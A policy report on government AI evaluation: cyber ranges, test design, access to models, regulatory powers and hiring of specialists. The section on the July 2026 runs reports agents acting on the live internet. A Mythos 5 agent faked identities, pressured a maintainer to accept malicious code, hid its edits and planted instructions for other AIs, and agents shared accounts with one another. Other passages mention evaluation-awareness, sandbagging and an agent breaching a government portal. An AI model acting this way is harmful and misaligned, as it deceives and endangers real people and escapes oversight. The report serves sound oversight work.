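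If every model fails, calling them "vulnerable" doesn't distinguish between them. A more useful measure is how much time and skill a successful attack takes. Safeguards that stop amateurs but that a specialist can break in two months still keep most people out, and the developer can try to make them take longer to break. A public body should publish the time and skill required but withhold the method, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

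### Choices for a team of limited size

The team has to divide its time between many small tests and a few elaborate ones. AISI's narrow cyber suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, which is enough to follow a trend. A range comes closer to a real attack but takes months to build. In May 2026 AISI had two, too few for its estimates of how quickly abilities were growing. A new team should probably start with small tests and build one range in the area that worries its government most, since it can reuse many existing small tests but would have to build most of the range itself.

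Testing before release gives the developer time to respond, but the tested version may differ from the one released, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview illustrate. Tests after release cover the actual product, and they may be the only ones possible for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. AISI had also found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing a closed model therefore gives some warning of what people will be able to download within a year.

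Even a test before release may come too late for some risks. AISI observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development, when a company's own staff are already using the model. This is a reason to test at several points, though it means more work for the same testers.

General engineers can run most tests, but judging whether a task matters takes a specialist. A layman may be alarmed by a model's advice on a laboratory procedure that is in any textbook, or may think advice harmless when it supplies the one step that beginners get wrong. Teams can get some of this expertise from outside. AISI had help with Zero Energy from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the network's security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Outside help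 works for a project with a start and an end, but it works badly when a team needs a biologist for every new release.

The team can run tests on its own computers or on the developer's. A closed model usually stays on the developer's machines and the team sends requests to it, but the team can host the simulated network. This requires its own engineers and security staff, but if the developer hosts everything, it can see the tests and may learn to expect them. The computing cost of an attempt can be small. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so twelve runs at that price would cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' pay.

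Publication lets outsiders check the work and other governments use it. It can also help attackers and spoil the tests, and companies may share less with a body that publishes everything. When Raconteur counted 22 models tested by AISI, AISI had published only two detailed evaluations. It could reasonably publish more about method than about tasks: the number of attempts, the token limit, the model version, and which safeguards were on. Without those details, readers cannot tell how meaningful a result such as "3 in 10" is.

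### Tests that models outgrow

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI's narrow suite also includes six tasks that would take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a 2.5-million-token limit, so these tasks can't be used to measure further progress.

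Zero Energy was meant to go unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, which contained a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy's network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, leaving out one run that an infrastructure problem cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, and the five hours in the headlines was its fastest run.

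Time and cost on the range still distinguish the two models, although the completion rate does not. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, because a larger budget or better tools might have helped them. But the models could do worse against a real company, because in the test no human defenders were watching, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test models from both inside and outside the network.

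### Models that recognise a test, and tests that understate ability

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also do badly on purpose at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is good evidence that an agent can find out who is testing it, but not that it then behaves differently. A team can study that by varying the clues that reveal the test and comparing the agent's behaviour.

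Perhaps more often, a test understates a model's ability because the testers did not get its best performance. Getting that performance, known as elicitation, requires enough tokens, suitable tools and clear instructions. AISI deliberately understates ability by capping models at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds with a given probability. Even at 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still improving as its budget grew.

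A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the skill being tested. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

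*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model's success on a test establishes a lower bound on what it can do, while failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. A developer that cites a model's failure on a test as proof of safety should therefore have to disclose the testers' budget, tools and number of attempts.

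### The runs of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI's testing reached real people. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that it was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs in total, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

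On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

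Staff reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Putting a confidence interval on that fraction would be a mistake because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

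Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code, and it planted instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them.

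The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. It admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported that researchers halted the exercise after around an hour. That hour began with the alert, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour started on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

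AISI gave several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for those earlier models and did not review the decision soon enough. The mistake in the instructions is only part of the explanation, because some agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

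AISI could not establish whether the agent knew that its targets were real, according to a passage from the technical report that Willison quotes. An agent that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid in the real world, so the incident is weak evidence about how Mythos 5 treats people it knows to be real. The agent's belief makes little difference to the safety of testing, because the maintainer received the same messages either way.

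AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, now that it had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It also said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still settling the scope. AISI carried out the Zero Energy runs that it reported in December without internet access.

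Private evaluators and AI companies had similar accidents that summer, so AISI was not unusually careless. But a public team that copies its methods should include security engineers and people to monitor tests live in its staffing estimate, and assume that a serious incident will eventually stop part of its work for weeks. It should also review old permissions whenever a much stronger model arrives.

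### What the testing has changed

The best-documented effect is on government advice. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix weaknesses within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the warnings followed AISI's evaluation. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of the advice was new, so the test added urgency more than content. This evidence does not show how many organisations followed the advice.

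AISI says the July incident changed how it tests models. By late September, it was also running simulations to test for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. It found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI can now look for a wider range of failures, including one it had not anticipated in June.

There is less evidence that AISI's testing has changed the models themselves. AISI shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen safeguards before release, and it has described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. This work has plausibly led to changes, since the companies would have little reason to keep giving AISI access if they learned nothing. However, AISI and the developers both benefit if the arrangement appears to work. Mint's *OpenAI,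 Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that after the July incident, Anthropic thanked AISI for its leadership and OpenAI wrote about the importance of collaborating with outside evaluators, but neither statement identifies a change to a model.

AISI does not claim in its April report on Mythos Preview or its May update that its results delayed or changed a release. It cannot order a developer to do either, and it sees models before release only under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Companies also run their own tests, so when a safeguard improves after an AISI report, the developer may already have known about the weakness.

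A public team could get better evidence fairly cheaply. For each serious finding, it could record the date it told the developer, ask what the developer already knew, and repeat the test on the version released to the public. After a year or two, it could publish the totals without naming any weakness that people could still exploit.

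## Securing access to models and the power to act

A public body that wants a stronger position than AISI's needs to know what access it requires, how it will get that access, and what it is allowed to do about what it finds.

### What an overseer may need to see

Testers usually start with the product the public uses, but it cannot answer every question about risk.

| Access to | Question it helps to answer | What it can miss |
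|---|---|---|
| The released model | What can an ordinary user get it to do? | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version without safeguards | What could it do for someone who got past the safeguards? | How hard it is to get past them |
| Internal models | What can the company's own staff and agents already do? | How the finished product will behave |
| Training and safety records | Did the company look for this danger, and what did it find? | Anything the company did not write down |
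| Logs | What has the model actually done, and to whom? | Actions outside the logged systems |
| Staff | Why did the company make this decision, and who disagreed? | What employees don't know or won't say |

A company may claim that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. If the released model refuses to help, it may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have stopped it. Testers can tell which if they also have the version without safeguards. But testing either version won't show whether one of the company's agents broke into somebody's server last month, so the overseer also needs the logs.

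An overseer should usually ask for the least access it needs to answer its question. Source code and internal records reveal much more than a model's answers do, and an overseer that obtains them has to protect them.

### Voluntary access, and the hold of September 2026

Voluntary agreements are quick to make because they don't require legislation, and a company may share things under them that a law would not have covered. The US government also relies on them. In May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

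The drawback is that access can stop. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could give AISI the power to compel a company to share a model. That autumn, AISI lost some of its access for several weeks.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no reason at the time. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that week.

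A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to have complied. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September, but that the British government played down its likely effect.

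If a model can find weaknesses in government networks, it is reasonable to fix them before more people get the model. But a head start of a fixed length, say two weeks, would have addressed that concern and let AISI plan its tests, which is harder when the hold lasts until Washington finishes its own review.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed this the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country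 relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. If the same policy explains why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days. The illustrative team of eight needs about 11 calendar days to test a model, so even a 17-day hold could make it miss an entire pre-release test.

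The reversal allows companies to share models with AISI but does not require them to. AISI still needs the consent of both the company and the White House, and if either refuses, Britain can't rely on another royal summit to resolve the matter.

A British law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so the condition would not have applied. If a British law conflicted with an American order, a company would probably obey the government that can block its exports. The law would be more useful when a company wants British customers but refuses the tests because it finds them inconvenient.

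### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator the legal powers that AISI lacks. Christoph sets out how the steps follow one another:

1. **Information request (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model. It must state its legal basis and purpose, what it wants and by when.
2. **Model evaluation (Article 92).** If the information is not enough, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.
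3. **Required measures (Article 93).** If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, the office can require the company to comply with the law or reduce the risk. In the most extreme cases it can have the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

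Before evaluating a model or issuing an order, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company under the Act. If the company offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This could save both sides months of argument, but a promise too vague to check would achieve little.

Accounts differ on the maximum fine for refusing information or access. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, and Mondaq at the full 3% or €15 million. Mondaq is probably right, since it traces the lower maximum to Article 99 and applies it to providers of AI systems, not of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €200 million at 1% and €600 million at 3%.

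The office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly correct, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI providers, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Commissioner Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 to 30 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

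Besides the questions about training data, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor a model after release. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. On 11 October, seven weeks after the requests went out, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had not named the companies. The requests, which were the first use of the powers, are meant only to gather information and do not mean that a company has broken the law.

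The prospect of legal powers may also make companies more willing to share information. On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about that month's hacking incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The companies might have done so anyway, but they knew the office would soon be able to demand the same information.

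### What a duty to report would change

An information request works only if the overseer knows there is something to ask about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to files. Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. That was 12 to 16 weeks after it happened.

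A delay like this can have three parts: the time before the developer notices the breach, the time before it tells the government, and the time before the government tells the public. A duty to report shortens only the second part. To take invented dates, suppose the breach happened on 15 June and the law required developers to report an incident within three days of discovering it. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 22 June, the Australian government would have known by 25 June, 90 days before the public did. If OpenAI had discovered it on 15 September, the government would have known by 18 September, only five days before the public did.

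Developers should also have a duty to log what their agents do on outside systems and to check those logs, because a company that doesn't check them will have nothing to report.

An early report would have let Australian officials secure the portal and find out which files the agent had opened. It could also have warned other governments before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Developers must report incidents to the EU immediately, according to cash.ch, and a new US task force said on 9 October that they must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. But a report to Brussels or Washington doesn't help an official in Canberra unless someone passes it on, so the duty should also require developers to tell the system's owner that their agent entered it.

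### Evaluators who work inside the company

The company usually decides what counts as an incident, and it may be slow to recognise one that embarrasses it. A person who works inside the company can notice problems that nobody has reported.

Bank supervision is the usual precedent for giving regulators ongoing access to a company. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks throughout the year. The examiners read internal reports, meet managers and follow a problem from one month to the next, so they don't need to guess which document to request. At an AI company, an examiner could see how staff use an internal model, or hear about a test that nearly went wrong.

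In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators would differ from bank examiners in an important way. A bank examiner is a public official whom the law entitles to be there, whereas a third-party evaluator is the company's guest. How much the public gains will depend on the terms:

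- whether the evaluators can see internal models and logs, or only what the company selects
- whether they can tell a regulator about a danger without the company's permission
- who pays them, and who can remove them
- whether they can publish a disagreement with the company.

Until an agency knows these terms, it should not reduce its own testing on the strength of the promise.

Continuous presence also takes a lot of staff. Placing two people at each of five companies would require ten specialists, about a quarter of the EU AI Office's safety unit. Those ten would know their own companies well but have less time to compare companies. A smaller agency could place people inside a company only for the months around a major training run or release.

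Having supervisors present at a company does not guarantee that anyone will act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that the Fed's own supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to get the bank to fix them quickly.

### A ladder of measures

Suspension is too drastic a response to most findings, so an overseer needs measures ranging from mild to severe and a rough idea of the evidence and time each requires. The times in this table are planning estimates, not legal deadlines.

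| Measure | Evidence the overseer needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A reason for asking | Days to send, weeks to get and check an answer |
| Test of the model | A doubt that the answer leaves open, or an expert's warning | 2 to 12 weeks |
| Binding commitment | A specific risk and a remedy that someone can check | 1 to 3 months |
| Order to fix a fault | A breach of the law, or a serious danger that testers can reproduce | Weeks to months |
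| Limited release | Good reason to think that wide release would be dangerous | Days, if the launch has not happened |
| Withdrawal or recall | Strong evidence of grave harm that milder measures would not prevent in time | Hours to days in an emergency |
| Fine | Proof of an intentional or negligent breach | A year or more |

A fine comes last because it takes the longest, not because it is a stronger measure than withdrawal. It punishes a breach and may deter the next one, but the model stays on sale in the meantime. An overseer may therefore need to order an immediate fix before imposing a fine.

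Penalties short of a ban, such as fines, also deter companies better than a ban that nobody expects. Suppose a company could fix a fault for €50 million, and a ban would cost it €5 billion. If the company thinks there is only a 0.5% chance of a ban over this fault, the expected cost of ignoring it is €25 million, so the company saves money by doing nothing. A 40% chance of a €200 million fine has an expected cost of €80 million, which makes the fix worthwhile. These figures are invented, and companies also care about their reputations, but the example shows why a smaller penalty can be more effective if the regulator is likely to use it.

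Severe measures require the most evidence, yet the overseer may have to use them before it has time to collect much. A temporary restriction can help. For example, the overseer could limit a release for two weeks while testers finish their work, and then lift the restriction unless the testers find something serious.

The US government used measures near the top of this ladder in 2026 without a law like the EU's. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time a US administration had asked to restrict a model's launch in advance. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that the government had already placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then pulled its Mythos and Fable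 models. So a government can act quickly if companies believe it has other ways to hurt them.

EU law provides for nearly all of these measures. AISI has only the first two, and often depends on the company's cooperation even for those.

### How much discretion should a supervisor have?

The legal scholar Peter Wills argues for supervision, in which a regulator can gather information from frontier developers and has wide discretion over how to respond. The alternative is to write detailed rules and punish companies that break them.

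The case for giving supervisors discretion is that nobody can write the right rules early enough. Before July 2026, few people would have drafted a rule against an agent that invents false identities to get malicious code accepted. A regulator bound by detailed rules would have had to wait for an amendment, whereas a supervisor with discretion could have told the developer the same day to cut off its agents' internet access, then relaxed the restriction when better controls were in place. A company can also comply with the wording of fixed rules without reducing the danger, but a supervisor who knows the company can ask whether the risk has fallen.

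Officials are hard to hold accountable when they don't have to follow a published standard. Companies can't predict what the officials will want, and courts have little to judge their decisions against. Officials also apply much of their pressure in private, so the public may not know whether a supervisor demanded a change or decided not to.

Officials may also use the power for other purposes, such as protecting domestic industry or punishing a critic. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that companies needed government approval for the partners they gave early access to. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The hold on AISI raised a similar concern, since one stated reason was that the companies were American. This was informal political pressure, not the kind of supervision Wills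 proposes, but it shows how hard it is to challenge a request that has no published criteria.

The opposite danger is capture, in which supervisors come to see a company's problems as the company does. Those who work with it every day depend on its cooperation, hear its explanations first and may hope to work there. Wide discretion makes capture harder to detect, because a lenient decision looks much like a carefully judged one.

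Rotating staff, recording reasons in writing and letting companies appeal would reduce these risks, though each takes time. Discretion seems easier to justify for questions than for orders, because a company can answer an unnecessary question in some hours, while an unnecessary order to withdraw a model can deprive millions of people of a tool they use. A government could reasonably let supervisors look into almost anything that bears on safety, but require serious orders to meet a published test and be open to appeal. In an emergency, supervisors could act first, but the order would expire after, say, 14 days unless they published their reasons.

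### Short notice, leaked secrets and unused powers

Even guaranteed access may come too late for testers to finish their work. The illustrative team needs 60 person-days to test a model. If a company provides the model five working days before launch, eight testers can supply only 40, so they must drop a third of the work. That assumes the testers are free when the model arrives, which they usually won't be. An access agreement should specify a minimum number of working days and what happens if the company replaces the model halfway through testing. Early access to an unfinished version would also help, because testers could prepare their tools before the final version arrives.

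A leak of business plans loses a company money, but anyone who copies its model can run it without the company's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. A public body with weak security could therefore increase the danger it exists to reduce. A leak would probably also end its voluntary access, and even a regulator with a legal right to access would face more resistance the next time it asked. Public bodies should test models through an interface where that is enough, and read sensitive records on the company's premises instead of keeping copies.

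Regulators also need equipment and staff to use their legal powers. The Commission's power to evaluate advanced models had applied since August 2026, but in September it was still building its own secure environments for testing them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It could appoint outside experts in the meantime, but they too would need a secure environment to work in.

Officials may also leave a power unused because they fear a lawsuit, a diplomatic dispute or the loss of a helpful relationship. The EU's experience with the Digital Services Act suggests that they don't have to start with the most severe measure. Christoph writes that the Commission opened its first proceedings against large platforms within months, and that none produced a fine in the first year. He argues that the platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission ask questions and publish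 preliminary findings. This is plausible, but he does not measure how much their behaviour changed, and the approach would stop working if companies learned that preliminary findings never led to further action.

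## Hiring and keeping technical specialists

An agency with the right to inspect a company's source code still needs someone who can read it. Few people can, and AI companies pay them far more than governments. Many who join a public body leave within a few years.

### Which skills, and how deep

"AI expert" is too vague a job description to recruit from. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff, lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who attack models, people who understand AI chips and people who forecast what the next models will do. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert that closed in September 2026, distinguishes research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, from research engineers, who build the software to run them.

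Some jobs combine fields that few people have studied together. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* calls for hands-on work with biological AI models, maintainable code, and enough molecular biology to judge whether a computational result would matter in a laboratory. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026) also requires specialist experience for legal officers, who must have worked for at least two years in digital, competition or product safety law (three without a master's degree), including hands-on audits, investigations or other compliance work.

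Not everyone needs to be able to build a test. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it with the people who do. Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists but could not have built a detector. In one experiment, he and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

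| Task | Expertise it needs |
|---|---|
| Build a test, attack a safeguard, secure a sandbox | Contributory, in machine learning or security |
| Judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work | Contributory, in biology or chemistry |
| Question a company about its safety report | Interactional in AI, with a tester to consult |
| Investigate a breach and draft an order | Contributory in law and investigation, interactional in AI |
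| Decide whether to restrict a release | Interactional in AI and in the risk, plus experience of deciding on incomplete evidence |

Someone with interactional expertise can spot an evasive answer but is unlikely to find a weakness that the company has missed. People acquire this expertise by talking to practitioners, and most frontier AI practitioners work for the companies under supervision. An official who learns the subject only from them may well absorb their opinions too. So even an agency that mainly reads documents needs some people who can do the technical work themselves.

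### Ways to hire them

The most direct way to hire and keep technical specialists is a special pay scale. AISI's top technical level pays £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base salary and a £70,395 technical allowance. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, so it is worth about £21,600 a year instead of the £42,000 it would be worth on the full amount.

An agency can also ask for an exemption from normal recruitment rules. British departments can bring in specialists without open competition for up to two years to meet an urgent need, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). CAISI has a similar power, called direct-hire authority, according to *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job advert from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This lets managers choose among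 qualified applicants without ranking them or giving preference to veterans.

The post in that advert is fixed-term, and managers can extend it to up to four years without another competition. New staff may have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless they receive written certification that keeping them advances the public interest. An engineer with a secure job elsewhere might hesitate to accept that condition.

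In a secondment, another employer temporarily lends a specialist to a public body. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists lawyers whom firms lent to Britain's competition regulator for five to eight months, and academics who went to the Foreign Office for 24 months. If a specialist needs three months to become useful, a five-month secondment leaves two months of useful work. Universities are safer lenders than AI companies, since a developer's employee might test a rival's model and then return to their employer. CAISI planned to use guest researchers and work with nonprofits as well as hire, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

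Contractors suit projects with an end date, such as SpecterOps' work on AISI's Zero Energy test. An agency that hires them has to check whether they also work for the companies it oversees.

Training existing regulators is slower, but they already know how to run an investigation and are probably more likely to stay. A bank examiner or product safety inspector could perhaps learn to question an AI developer within a year. Few would learn to build a cyber range in that time, so training mostly provides interactional expertise.

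### What they pay

| Employer | Date | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, research scientists and engineers | September 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 a year |
| CAISSI, technical staff | February 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 a year |
| EU contract staff, function group IV | Rates from July 2025 | €4,449 to €6,445 a month, before allowances |
| Leading AI companies, technical staff | 2025 | Packages of $1 million or more are common |

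The company figure is Transformer's description of total compensation, not an advertised salary. The EU figures are basic pay for the grade of the AI Office's contract specialists. They come from a listing for another Commission post on EU Bubble Jobs, a jobs site. EU staff pay little tax, so comparing gross pay makes the EU job look worse paid than it is.

At the exchange rate Transformer used, £145,000 is about $196,000, almost the same as CAISSI's maximum. Both are about a fifth of a million-dollar package, and no plausible pay reform would close that gap. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AISI successful at attracting top technical people despite its lower salaries, and it can offer things that a single company can't, such as early access to several companies' models. (This gives AISI another reason to worry about losing access.)

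Public pay still matters even when it is below what the companies offer. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research institute, advertised an AI security post in London at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's lowest technical level starts over £13,000 above the top of that range. A rise of that size would not attract someone who wants a million dollars, but it could make public service affordable for someone renting in London.

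EU pay depends heavily on factors other than scarce skills, such as family circumstances. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* estimated that 2024 recruits who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month with two years' experience and €4,670 with more than five. Having two children under six would raise the more experienced recruit's pay to €6,170, adding about three times as much as the extra experience did.

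In the United States, a bill before Congress would let CAISSI hire up to 15 technical experts at executive pay rates, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it.

### How AISI used its exemption

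British law normally requires departments to fill posts on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, can make exceptions. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that it was competing for people who expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

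The Commission responded by approving whole classes of posts in advance. AISI could then hire within a class without seeking approval for each person, provided it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported whom it had appointed. When AISI kept to these terms, the Commission let it make more appointments. The Commission publishes senior appointments, and its list for April to September 2025 includes 15 people at AISI, each appointed for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers.

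AISI grew to over 100 technical staff in less than three years, but the exemption explains only part of this. Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that within three months of its founding, AISI had hired people with over 50 years' combined experience at frontier companies. Most of that hiring probably happened before the Commission agreed to anything. AISI also had plenty of money and an office in London, and it could hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs.

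The Commission's account is a success story written by one of the two bodies involved. It omits how long AISI takes to hire someone and how long people stay. Applicants in 2026 could still face up to six hiring stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, which would be hard to complete in a week.

An exemption also makes it easier to hire friends. AISI's interviews and published list are sensible protections against this, and any government that copies the exemption should copy them too. Security vetting also limits AISI's openness to foreigners. Its biology advert requires the highest ordinary level, for which candidates typically need around ten years of residence in Britain.

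### Why the EU safety unit took so long to fill its top posts

When the EU AI Office opened in mid-2024, it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) suggested that an announcement would come that summer at the earliest. The safety unit had no permanent head until December 2025, when Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) reported the appointment. The adviser's post was still vacant then, and Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor, took it as the EU began to enforce its rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

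More junior specialists could wait between 4 and 15 months for a post. Candidates for the 2027 posts had to register in the EU's recruitment database and express interest by 8 September 2026. Each time a post becomes vacant during 2027, the Commission searches for the best matches and may invite them to an interview and a computer-based multiple-choice test, which they must pass before they can start. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment. The first contract lasts one year, with the first nine months on probation, and people who have another offer rarely move to Brussels on these terms.

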